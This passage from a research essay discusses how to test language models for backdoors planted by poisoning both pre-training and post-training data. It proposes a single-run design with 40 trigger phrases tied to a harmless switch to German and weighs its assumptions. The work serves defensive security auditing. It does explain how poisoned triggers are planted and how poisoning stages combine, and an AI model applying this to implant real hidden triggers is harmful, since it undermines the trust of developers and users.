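Existing benchmarks cover only parts of a combined attack. PoisonBench poisons preference data and PoisonForge poisons fine-tuning data, but neither also poisons pre-training data. Sanderson and colleagues call for "end-to-end security auditing" of post-training to replace the stage-by-stage tests they describe as standard today, but they do not lay out a procedure. No benchmark, developer document or official guidance from 2025 or 2026 appears to call for a test with poison in both pre-training and post-training data.

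Developers could object that they can't afford to test combined attacks because there are too many combinations. Five stages, each either clean or poisoned, already give 32, without varying the amount of poison, the trigger or the behaviour. When a model costs many millions of dollars to train, even a second pre-training run is hard to justify.

Many of the 32 combinations can branch from the same base models, which reduces the training needed. Testing a well-chosen half of them is enough to estimate each stage's separate effect and every interaction between two stages, provided that interactions among three or more stages are small. That assumption may be wrong, since a clean DPO stage was enough to stop SFT and reward-model poison from working together.

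The cost of training a very large model several times is a stronger objection, but a developer could test all four arms in one model by extending the harmless backdoors that Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggested. The developer could randomly divide 40 unusual phrases into four groups of 10. One group would appear with a switch to German only in pre-training, another only in post-training, a third in both and the last in neither. Comparing the groups' ASRs would test for an interaction without an extra pre-training run.

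This design assumes that the phrases do not affect one another. Sivapiromrat and colleagues found that similar triggers can, so the phrases should be as different as possible. The model might also learn to respond in German to any odd phrase, but testing the unused phrases would reveal this. A single run cannot show how much the result depends on the seed. The backdoors would also remain in the model, so a developer would probably prefer to run this test in a large research run rather than in a model meant for release.
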